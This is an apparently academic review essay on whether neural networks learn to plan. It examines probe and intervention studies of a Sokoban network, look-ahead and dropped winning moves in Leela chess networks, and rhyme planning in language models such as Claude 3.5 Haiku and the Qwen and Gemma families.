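*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) presents ForageWorld, a large arena in which agents look for scattered patches of food that run out, while avoiding predators. Unlike Sokoban players, who see the whole board, these agents see only part of the arena. The study reports that recurrent agents trained by model-free methods developed structured behaviour that resembled planning, without a world model or special memory component.

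In foraging, a habit is especially easy to mistake for a plan. An agent that heads straight for a distant patch may have compared several patches and the danger on the way to each. It may instead be following a rule such as "go back to the last patch that still had food", which requires memory but no comparison. The researchers recommend studying the agents' behaviour and activations together, as neuroscientists do with animals, because scores reveal little about the agents' strategies.

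### The hardest combination to pass

Each of these tests rules out an explanation that another leaves open. Unfamiliar problems rule out a stored table. A change in what outcomes are worth rules out stored scores for actions, and a change in where actions lead rules out simple rules based on where rewards appeared. Extra time before the first move makes no difference to a rule that finishes in one pass. A demanding experiment would combine the tests by changing both what outcomes are worth and where actions lead in an unfamiliar problem, scoring only the first choice after the change, and varying the time available before it.

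It should also include several successful routes with different total costs, as in the puzzle with edge costs, where lowering the cost of one edge can change the best first step. A system that stops after finding one workable route would miss that change.

If a network passed all of these tests, particularly if training had never included such changes, deliberation would be a good explanation but not the only one. In that puzzle, the network could spend its extra time finding the edges, then combine their costs in one step without computing a total for either path. If training did include the changes, the network might also have learned a larger set of direct responses that covers them, as the latent-state agent does in the two-step task.

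Guez and colleagues would not regard this as a serious gap. They ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and there is little reason to exclude it if only performance matters. But deliberation depends on whether a comparison causes the answer, and a perfect imitation may contain no comparison. In Sokoban, a few extra computation steps before the first move help the network solve more levels, but this would happen whether it was comparing routes or improving a single one. Researchers had to look for the routes in its activations, using probes and interventions, to find out which it was doing.

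## A plan found inside a Sokoban-playing network

If the Sokoban network works out routes before it moves, its activations should contain some record of those routes. Its activations are easier to search than most networks' because each square of the board has its own set. Researchers have used this layout to read and change the network's planned moves, and later to work out how it builds a plan.

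### The game and the network

A standard level has four boxes and four targets in a walled eight-by-eight grid. When the player steps into a box, the box moves one square in the same direction if the square beyond it is free. The median level in the easiest training set takes 30 moves to solve.

The network that Guez and colleagues designed runs its three recurrent layers three times before each move, and each run through all three is called a tick. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square. The first number from every square forms one map of the board, the second forms another, and so on, and these maps are called channels. A layer updates each square using kernels, small grids of weights that combine the values at that square with those at its neighbours. It uses the same kernels at every square.

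### Reading the planned moves

Bush and colleagues reasoned that a plan on such a board could consist of facts about single squares. They trained linear probes to predict two of these facts. One is the side from which the player will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each probe chooses between up, down, left, right and never.

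The correct labels depend on what this particular network does later. If a level has two solutions, a probe has to predict which one the network will use, so solving the level isn't enough to get the labels right.

Each probe had 160 weights and received only the 32 numbers for one square. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be correct. They therefore calculated an F1 score for each label, which combines the share of true cases that the probe finds with the share of its predictions that are correct, and averaged the scores over the five labels. Probes on the activations scored far higher than probes on the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares helped a lot on the raw board but very little on the activations, which suggests that the network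 stores each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

Together, the predictions for all the squares usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, sometimes with a gap. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar plans in a network they trained for about eight times as long. On hard levels, their probe for box moves had an F1 score of 86%, and their probe for the player's moves scored 72%. The box probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

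### A plan that improves with time

Bush and colleagues made their network wait for five moves at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The plan decoded with probes matched the network's later moves more closely as the ticks went by. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plans also became longer. So the network probably solves more levels when it has time to wait because it can work out more of the plan before making a push that it can't undo.

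The probes also help explain why the network sometimes walks in loops before touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues compared each step in a loop with a step at the same point in another game. The plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% in the other games. It rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and by 0.60 elsewhere. So the network tends to walk in loops when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster during those loops.

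Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of their network every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The copies whose plans were easier to read gained more from extra time. We would expect this if the plans caused the gain, but it is weak evidence by itself because many abilities improve together during training.

It is harder to show that the network evaluates its plans. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, the probes first decode a direct route for a box, which is blocked, and then a longer route around the obstacle. In another, the network changes which box it plans to push to which target. These changes look like corrections of bad plans, but a network could also make them by repairing a single plan. The researchers selected the examples as illustrations and didn't count how often such changes occur.

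### Making the network take the long way

To test whether the network uses the plans that the probes read, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In one set, the player could take either route to reach the boxes. In the other, three boxes stood next to targets and the player could push the fourth to its target by either route. They designed 25 levels of each kind, then rotated and mirrored them to make 200 of each. When the researchers don't interfere with the network, it takes the short route.

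A linear probe has 32 weights for each label, and adding these weights to a square's activations makes the probe more likely to predict that label there. Bush and colleagues added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the weights for a direction at one square to start the player or the box along the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with weights from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size.

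| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random lists worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between probes. Perhaps disturbing the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to make the network avoid it. The trained lists still did much better in every layer, especially the third. They supplied only the start of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the plan after four moves follows the long route.

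Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on about 24,000 data points from difficult standard levels. They tried to change single planned moves, including moves that had no good alternative. They also edited the activations more precisely, raising the probe's score for the new direction to a chosen value and setting its scores for the other labels to zero. The network followed the changed plan in 49.3% of cases for boxes and only 7.1% for the player.

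Some of the requested pushes would have trapped a box against a wall, and the network seemed to resist them. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also tried the other three directions and counted a success if the network followed any of them without an obvious trap. This raised the success rates to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player. When they stopped editing, the network usually found a better plan and followed it. They suggest that some edits failed because they changed only one square, leaving activations elsewhere that contradicted the new move.

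The near-perfect results for the player's route in Bush and colleagues' levels therefore don't carry over to arbitrary moves in hard levels. The results for boxes carry over better, and together the two experiments are strong evidence that the network acts on its stored plans for boxes. Neither experiment tests whether the network compares those plans with alternatives, because the interventions directly suppress a route or insert a move. A test of comparison would change how good a rejected route appears and leave the choice to the network.

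### How a path grows

Researchers have since worked out from the weights of a network of this design what many of its parts do. Its three layers have 96 channels in total, and the researchers identified 59 that carry the plan, which they call path channels. For example, a strong value at a square in a "right" channel means that if a box is on that square, the player will push it right. Other path channels do the same for the player's own moves or combine several directions.

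A plan starts as short fragments near boxes and targets, where kernels in the part of the network that reads the board produce strong values. Other kernels then extend these fragments one square at a time. If the "right" channel has a strong value at one square, an extension kernel raises the value at the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. This encodes how a push changes a box's position, so it forms part of a world model that nobody designed or trained separately. A second set of kernels extends fragments backwards from the targets, through the squares that a box would have to come from. In an open corridor, the fragment from the box and the fragment from the target grow towards each other and join.

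Separate kernels make turns by passing a value from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so a path usually continues straight until something stops it. Walls stop a path by adding negative values to the path channels. Other negative values keep a path from running past its target.

When two directions are possible at the same square, their channels suppress each other and the stronger one wins. This would cause trouble if the player had to push one box to the right across a square and later push another box down from it. The network avoids the problem by keeping the later move in a long-term channel, which doesn't take part in the competition. Once the player has made the earlier push, the network transfers the later move to a short-term channel.

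The network then turns the boxes' paths into moves for the player. To push a box down, the player must stand on the square above it, so one channel for the player's downward moves copies a box channel, shifted up by one square. Other kernels find a path from the player to the box, and a last group of channels picks out the next move. The player's route depends heavily on the boxes' paths, which may help explain why Taufeeque and colleagues could rarely change a move by editing the player's route alone.

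### Backing out of a dead end

The researchers built a 20-by-20 level to see what happens when a path fails. The network works backwards from the target and extends a path upwards, which the box would follow down. The path reaches a fork where it can continue up or turn left, and the channels for these options are named "down" and "right" after the direction the box would move. The kernels that extend a path straight are stronger than those that turn it, so the "down" channel suppresses the "right" channel and the path continues up.

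The path then meets a wall, turns, and continues in the "right" channel until it meets a second wall, which produces a strong negative value. The extension kernels carry this value back along the path, just as they carry positive values, and the path weakens square by square. Eventually the "down" channel is too weak at the fork to stop the "right" channel from growing there. The new path follows the other branch and joins the fragment that started at the box.

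To check this explanation, the researchers changed the negative values near the second wall to positive ones. The network no longer backed out, and its plan ran straight through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for moments when part of a path lost more than half its strength in one step after a neighbouring value had turned negative. Making the neighbouring value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The researchers think the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also come from the competition between directions and from rules that keep boxes out of traps.

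### How much depends on these channels

Clearing the contents of the network's 59 path channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also cleared 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%. The path channels therefore matter far more than the others, though the network can still solve some levels without their stored contents.

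Using an explanation to repair a failure is a better test of it. The complete network accepts only boards of the size it trained on, but Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final layers with a probe that reads the next move, so it could play on larger ones. It solved 64 of 484 levels more than ten squares long in both directions. It solved simple zigzag levels on boards up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on anything larger, no matter how much extra time it had.

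The extension kernels explain this limit. A path's values fade as it grows, and in this network they disappear after 10 to 15 squares. If each square passed on 70% of its value, less than 1% would be left after 15 squares. With kernels 1.4 times as strong, each square would pass on 98%, and about 74% would be left. The real calculation is more complicated, but multiplying the kernels by 1.2 did let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, and multiplying them by 1.4 let it solve a 40 by 40 version of the level with the dead end. The researchers didn't retrain the network, so it must already have had a method that works over longer distances, with weights too weak to extend a path that far.

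They examined four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights. All four developed similar kernels for extending paths in both directions, and most of the networks showed the same competition between directions. By a narrower count than the one that gave 59, the new networks had 28 to 36 channels for planned moves, and the original had 38.

### Competing paths and complete plans

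Taufeeque and colleagues had doubted that the network searches, because they found no sign that it held two plans at once and a probe trained to read each plan's value failed. The reverse-engineering provides some of the missing evidence. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both routes had similar strengths at first, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. The network can therefore represent at least two candidate paths for one box at once.

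The network also predicts where each push would move the box and whether a wall would stop it. These predictions cover only part of what a push can change, since moving one box may also block another. But the definition of deliberation allows rough predictions, and these are more specific than a general score for the position.

The network's criterion for choosing between paths is less clear. Training penalised every step, so a criterion that matched the reward would favour short routes, but the values in the path channels don't measure length. The network normally chooses the shorter route because that route connects first and then suppresses its rivals. In one experiment, the researchers placed a short and a long route in the network's starting activations, each missing only two squares. The network extended both and chose the long one, which reached the target with a stronger value because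 it could grow in a straight line.

This resembles the maze program that moves towards whichever neighbouring cell receives a number first, which doesn't deliberate because it never evaluates the alternative. In the Sokoban network, however, the paths suppress each other, so the strength of the losing path can affect the result. The experiment with the two routes also suggests this, since the route that would normally lose won when it was given a head start. However, the head start changed how much of the route the network had already built, but not its real length.

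The network thus comes close to deliberating about where to push a single box, using a crude standard that mixes whether a path works with how quickly and strongly it connects. This counts as deliberation only if a partial path can be a candidate, and Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search does allow partial plans. Nobody has shown that the network produces two complete solutions to a level, such as two ways of matching all four boxes to targets, and chooses the one with the better predicted result.

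The researchers who reverse-engineered the network have also become more cautious in describing it. The first version of their paper claimed a learned search and a value function in its title, and its text described the network as the kind of optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues had warned about. The current abstract describes a "planning-like algorithm" with part of a transition model and a form of backtracking. It leaves out the value function, though an appendix still includes one when matching parts of the network to the usual components of a search. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the path values affect which path survives but don't estimate the reward that would follow from it.

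Even on the cautious reading, this result is important for answer-only training. The rewards depended on boxes and finished levels, and no one gave the network a plan to imitate or a model of the game. It still learned to extend possible paths, abandon blocked ones and base its moves on those that remained.

### A small network on a convenient board

The network has about 1.29 million weights, and its design suits the game unusually well. Its activations keep the layout of the board, and a push changes only nearby squares, so such a network can easily learn to extend a path by one square. A language model receives its problem as a line of text and would have to build any similar map itself.

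Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence and in a recurrent network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. The detailed account of path channels and kernels covers only one network design and one game.

The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which shortens the player's walk. The researchers can't yet explain how it decides when to switch boxes. They also can't explain why moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes makes the network choose a different plan even though the best solution hasn't changed.

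## Look-ahead in chess networks, and right moves that are dropped

Leela's chess networks, like the Sokoban network, keep a separate set of activations for every square of the board. The most closely studied one is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It learned to imitate the results of a tree search, but researchers study it with the search switched off, so it chooses a move in a single pass. It has no recurrence, so unlike the Sokoban network, it can't use extra time before the first move.

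### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues wanted positions that would be hard to solve without looking ahead, since even people choose many moves by general rules. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded line of best play. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

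They ran a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 weights, on the same puzzles. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the player's moves a probability of 10% or less and the large network gave each of them at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was easy to follow once the first move had been played. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

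The small network also helped to produce an altered version of each position. A program tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and looked for one that cut the large network's probability for the winning move to less than 10% but hardly affected the small network's output. Such a change spoils the winning move for a reason that the small network misses, and that reason is more likely to involve later moves.

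### Traces of the third move

In the first experiment, the researchers ran the large network on the original position and on the altered one. They then repeated the original run, but replaced a single square's activations at one layer with those from the altered run, a technique called activation patching. If this lowers the winning move's probability, the replaced activations contained information that the network was using.

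In the early layers, the copy had the largest effect at the square where the two positions differed. In the last layers, it had the largest effect at the square where the first move lands, because the network computes a move's score from the squares where it starts and ends. In the layers between, the copy had an unusually large effect at the square where the third move would land. Copying that square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a fall of 1.88 lowers a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

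In the example, information about h4 has to reach g6 before it can raise the score of the knight move. It travels by attention, and each layer of this network has 24 attention heads. Each head uses a 64 × 64 table of weights that set how much information each square takes from every other. Jenner and colleagues found a head in the twelfth layer that often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. When they set the weight linking those two squares to zero, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

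The researchers also trained a probe to predict the square where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Such accuracy is possible because the researchers chose puzzles that each have a single best line that the large network can follow.

Another experiment suggests that the network works out what a piece would do from a square it hasn't reached yet. Some attention heads follow the moves of one type of piece, so in a rook head a square exchanges information mainly with squares a rook could reach from it. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's destination square through the heads for the piece that would land there. The log odds of the winning first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for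 other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. These results make it less likely that the network is just recognising h4 as part of a familiar attacking pattern, without representing a rook arriving there.

All these effects are weaker when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. The two squares are the same in 83% of the selected puzzles, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, compared with 47% of the full set. The evidence for look-ahead is therefore strongest for sacrifices and limited for ordinary positions.

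### How far ahead the network looks

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to later moves. In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's square also lowered the log odds of the winning first move. The seventh move appears to be close to the network's limit, since patching its square had only a small effect and probes predicted it correctly only slightly more often than probes on a random network did.

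The effect of a future move depends on how its square relates to earlier ones. It is largest when the opponent captures the piece the player has just moved and the player then moves somewhere else, and smallest when the player's next move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. Cruz found this order for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. The head in the twelfth layer also passes information from the fifth move's square, sometimes directly to the first move's square. This suggests that the network applies a general method at several distances, though Cruz says the experiments can't show whether it is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

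The opponent's replies are a gap in this account. Probes can decode them from the activations, but neither study found much direct effect from patching their squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be obvious in these puzzles. They also point out that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move worse.

### Two lines in one position

Following the best line several moves deep is look-ahead, but it doesn't involve comparing that line with others. Jenner and colleagues state that they didn't test whether the network compares several lines. Cruz tested this by searching for positions in which the network split its probability between two first moves, A and B.

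Out of 4,062,423 puzzles, 609 met all the conditions. The network had to give A and B a probability of at least 0.3 each. After either move, it had to give one reply at least 0.7, and after that reply, one third move at least 0.7. One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's solution, and the small network had to miss it. The solution couldn't end in checkmate, because the network seems to process mates differently. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and the reply in each line had to land on a different square from the third move.

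The altered positions had to work for both lines, so Cruz chose changes that left A and B legal but made the network much less likely to play either. He then copied activations from each altered position into the network's run on the original position, one square at a time.

Copying the square where one move lands consistently raised the odds of the other move, as expected, because the network computes each move's score partly from the square where it lands. The result for the third moves is more informative. Copying the square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other line. General damage to the network wouldn't favour A or B depending on which line the copied square belonged to.

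The Sokoban experiments did not include this kind of test. If the chess network followed only the line it was about to play, spoiling the other line would make no difference.

However, the shift could happen without any layer comparing A with B. The network's last step turns the scores of all legal moves into probabilities that add up to 1, so when one move's score falls, the probability of every other move rises. Suppose A has a probability of 0.5, B 0.4 and the remaining moves 0.1. If the copy halves B's weight before this last step, A rises to 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63, though A's own score hasn't changed. The head in the twelfth layer is consistent with this explanation, since it passes information from the third move to the first within each line and hardly any between the lines.

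A final step of this kind can still be the comparison that deliberation requires, if the scores depend on later moves that the network represents. Cruz's result suggests that they do here, because information stored at the square where B's third move would land affects B's score. This is the best evidence so far that a chess network compares candidate moves in one pass, but it is limited. The four puzzle groups Cruz reports contain 36 to 111 puzzles each, and the effect varies between groups. The network was already close to undecided in all of these puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show whether it follows a line to which it gives little probability.

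### Reading a move choice from each layer

A network could represent the right continuation and still play something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes a search for such cases in the same Leela network. The final part of the network, the policy head, turns the last layer's activations into a probability for every move. The researchers also applied the policy head after each earlier layer, setting the output of all later layers to zero and keeping only the steps that rescale the activations. This method, known as the logit lens, shows which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at that layer.

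The readings produce sensible play that improves with depth. In a tournament between them, the reading that skips the last three layers was rated 1117. Skipping two layers gave 1356, skipping one gave 1670, and the complete network reached 2268. In an example puzzle, the early layers give more weight to captures, later ones give more weight to checks, and the winning knight sacrifice ranks first at the end.

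In many puzzles, though, the right move ranks first in the middle of the network but no longer does by the end. The researchers applied much the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues and found 23,601 positions that the network solved and 8,648 in which it dropped the solution. They included a dropped position only if the complete network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so the network could finish the winning line even though it didn't start it.

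In one position where the network drops the right move, there is a checkmate in two that begins with a queen sacrifice on c8. After the second-to-last layer, the sacrifice has a probability of 54%, and a queen capture on a7, which loses the game, has 23%. After the last layer, the sacrifice has 29% and the capture has 64%.

In 87.3% of the positions where the network drops the correct solution, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and most of the winning moves are checks or captures. In 68.3% of these positions, the network plays a quiet move instead.

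### What the value head adds

The network also has a value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of the dropped positions, it estimates a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. In the example, its estimates are 100% after the sacrifice and 0.3% after the capture.

These estimates come from extra passes, run after the researchers had made each move on the board, so they don't show that the network had identified the better move when it chose the worse one. In the original position, the value head gives an average winning chance of 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in the solved positions. The value head can rate the right move higher when it evaluates the results of both moves, but the pass that chooses the move doesn't use this ability. A program that runs the value head after every legal move does use it, which helps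 explain why Leela solved more puzzles that way in the tests by Ruoss and colleagues.

The low estimate in the original position reflects how the network itself would play. If we average the value head's estimates after every legal move, weighted by each move's probability, we get 23.0%, which is close to the direct estimate. More than half of that comes from the correct move, which still has an average probability of 16.9%.

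### Could the middle layers be right by chance?

Because a reading is taken after every layer, the correct move has many chances to rank first at least once. A simple preference for forcing moves could also put it first. Most of the dropped solutions are checks or captures, so a layer that ranks forcing moves highly would often pick them without looking ahead, and a later layer might then correct that preference.

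To test this, the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on the dropped positions. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in the solved positions. The researchers also patched the third move's square and compared the effect with that of patching a random square. They counted look-ahead as present if the effect was larger than 95% of the effects of patching random squares, which was true of 85.9% of the 5,597 positions they could test.

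Look-ahead could be present without being the reason the correct move ranked first. To test this, the researchers took the 2,068 positions in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first after the second-to-last layer. In one attention head, they cut the link from the third move's square to the first move's square and checked whether the correct move still ranked first. They then cut the same link in a second head too, because that head partly does the same job.

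| Links cut | Correct move loses the lead | Its log odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Third move to first, in the main head | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| The strongest other link in that head | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| All 4,095 other links in that head | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Third move to first, in both heads | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| The strongest other link in each head | 7.5% | 1.7% |

Chance can't explain the gap between these rows, because a lucky guess wouldn't depend on the link that carries information about the third move. So look-ahead helped the network rank the solution first in a substantial share of the positions. The researchers treat their figures as lower bounds, since the information may also travel by other routes.

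The test doesn't cover every dropped position. The correct move led after the second-to-last layer in 3,781 of the 8,648. In the others it had led only earlier, in some cases perhaps before the two heads had acted, and a crude preference for checks remains a good explanation for those positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* claims that look-ahead operates normally in the dropped positions. The evidence supports this for the network's representation of later moves, but it doesn't show that look-ahead produced every dropped solution.

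When the network drops the right move, it meets one condition for deliberation but not another. It represents the winning continuation, and this raises the score of the right first move, but something else determines its answer. A researcher who found only the look-ahead would wrongly expect the network to play the right move, and one who saw only the answer might conclude that the network had never found that move.

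The correct move's lead at the second-to-last layer may reflect an unfinished evaluation, in which look-ahead counts for too little against other considerations, rather than a choice that the network later reversed. The network never stops at that layer, and the correct move often led there by a narrow margin, with a median probability of 39%.

### A preference for safe play

To identify those considerations, the researchers used the parts of an older Stockfish evaluation that measure things such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its favoured moves would change each measure. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

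They then pushed the network's choices away from these safe moves by adding numbers to its activations. The most effective version reduced the weight given to the opponent's threats just before the last layer. It recovered the right move in 71.7% of the 8,648 positions where the network had dropped it. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a far larger gain than random changes of the same size produced.

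This is good evidence that caution affects which move the network chooses, but the recovered moves needn't all be solutions that the late layers had suppressed. In the general set, the same change recovered 62.4% of the dropped puzzles and also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, so it must do more than restore suppressed solutions. Sacrifices are correct more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so a less cautious network would solve more puzzles anyway. The change also made the network fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved.

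The network's training target doesn't explain the dropped moves, because when the researchers ran the training search on these positions, on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Such positions probably never came up in training, and the caution seems useful in more typical ones. The last layer drops many of the solutions, but it also raises the network's playing strength by about 600 points.

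Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that their fine-tuning for play without search may restore some of these moves. The researchers found puzzles with the same pattern in four other Leela networks, but they tested its causes in only one network.

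## Candidates held inside a language model before it writes

A chess network receives the whole board and returns one move, whereas a language model produces text in order and can't change earlier words. It would therefore often help the model to represent a later word before it chooses an earlier one.

Researchers might find that a model represents one future word, that it represents several, or that it compares several and bases what it writes on that comparison. Only the last would be deliberation, and it is much harder to show.

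### How next-word training can reward planning

Ordinary training penalizes a language model based only on the probability it gives to each next word of an existing text, and the targets include no plans. But writers often know where a sentence is going, and this affects the words they write first. In a rhyming couplet, the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first, and the rest of the line has to lead up to that word. A model that can guess the last word can predict the earlier ones better.

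The choice between "a" and "an" shows the same effect. Suppose texts that begin "Someone who handles financial records is" continue with "accountant" in 70% of cases, "auditor" in 10% and "bookkeeper" in 20%. The right probability for "an" is then 0.7 + 0.1, or 0.8. A model could calculate this by representing all three nouns and adding the probabilities of those that begin with a vowel. It could instead represent only "accountant", or it could have learned that "an" tends to follow talk of financial records, without representing any noun. All three methods could lead it to write "an". Even the first isn't deliberation, because it adds probabilities without choosing between the nouns.

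A transformer can prepare in this way because attention lets later passes use activations from earlier positions. For example, a model can compute a rhyme at the end of one line and use it ten words later.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher-forcing, the usual practice of supplying the correct earlier words during training, reduces the pressure on a model to plan. If the model wrongly prefers "a" to "an", training still supplies "an", and the model can then predict "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own text would have to continue from the incorrect "a".

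### Two rhymes at a line break

The best-known evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. Researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Individual activations in a language model often respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to break the activations down into features that each tend to be active for one recognisable concept, and traced how the features influenced one another. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also supported features for comparisons, which helps explain why the line contains the word "like".

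The researchers then changed the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended its line with "habit" much more often, and the words before it changed to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green", the model could end its line with "green" even though that word doesn't rhyme. They inserted "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, this kind of change had an effect only at the line break.

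The model represented at least two candidate endings before the line began, and these representations affected the whole line. It is less clear whether the model compared the endings. Any system that writes the highest-scoring word would switch to "habit" if "rabbit" were suppressed, and both scores could come directly from the first line's sound and its mention of a carrot. The experiments didn't test whether the model worked out what a line ending in "habit" would be like before it chose "rabbit".

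The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model, and that nobody else can reproduce them because the model's weights are not public.

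### Planning one word ahead, and seldom a whole line

Hanna and Ameisen studied five models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights from the Qwen-3 family, whose weights are public. They say a model plans if its representation of a later word causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that suit it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and that may be why it writes "Austin" later. But it fails the second criterion if it would have written "is" without that representation.

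The sentence about financial records tests both criteria. The largest of the five models wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". In another test, the prompt was "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out the number but could not use it in time to choose the right verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

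Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned noun that were active before the models wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" in cases they had got right, and multiplying the features by five made them more likely to write it in cases they had got wrong. The middle-sized models also responded to these changes, so they seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. The changes made almost no difference where the right article was "a", which the models tend to write by default.

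Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the noun favours "an" simply because the two are closely associated. When they changed the noun's features and held all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, so "accountant" acts largely through other features, including some that select the article. This is good evidence that the model represents and uses one future word. The experiments didn't test whether it also represents "bookkeeper" and discards it.

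Couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen had each model write a second line for 985 first lines. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little planning. Features that mark an approaching line ending became active near the end of that line and made the model attend to the end of the first line. This brought over the features for the sound of the first line's ending, which then helped select a rhyming word.

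To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those of another couplet. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features affect the final word. They then took the second lines written with and without this change, removed the last word of each, and had the changed model complete both. It was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line, so although the earlier words had changed, they had not changed in a way that led up to the new rhyme.

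In a small minority of couplets, the largest model did prepare for a particular word a few words ahead. For example, a feature for "night" could be active before the model wrote "in the night". Planning a phrase this short is closer to choosing an article such as "a" or "an" than to planning a whole line.

### Where models keep the rhyme

Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion, calling planning a universal mechanism. They used a method called steering to study 23 open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, such as "pain" and "sick", they averaged a model's activations at the end of lines with the first rhyme and subtracted the average for lines with the second. They then added 1.5 times this difference at a single position in a new poem.

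One of the test poems begins "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Gemma2 9B normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when the researchers steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Across the models, steering at the last word of the first line produced the new rhyme nearly as often as the models normally rhymed, except in a few that already rhymed poorly.

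Steering at that word is weak evidence of a plan by itself. It may only make the model treat "wing" as a word that ends like "night", and the model could still choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line. Maar and colleagues therefore also tested whether the words in between lead up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. If they do, the model should restore the rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line. All the models did, and the result was similar for lines written under steering.

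These results and those of Hanna and Ameisen conflict less than they seem to. Only the last word is missing in this test, so a model can pass by preparing for the rhyme a few words ahead, as in "bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues also found that two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information into the second line in Gemma2 9B. These heads always attend to the end of the first line, but usually affect word choice only towards the end of the second. The tests also differ in that Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, and a model that can still attend to it has less need of hints from the second line.

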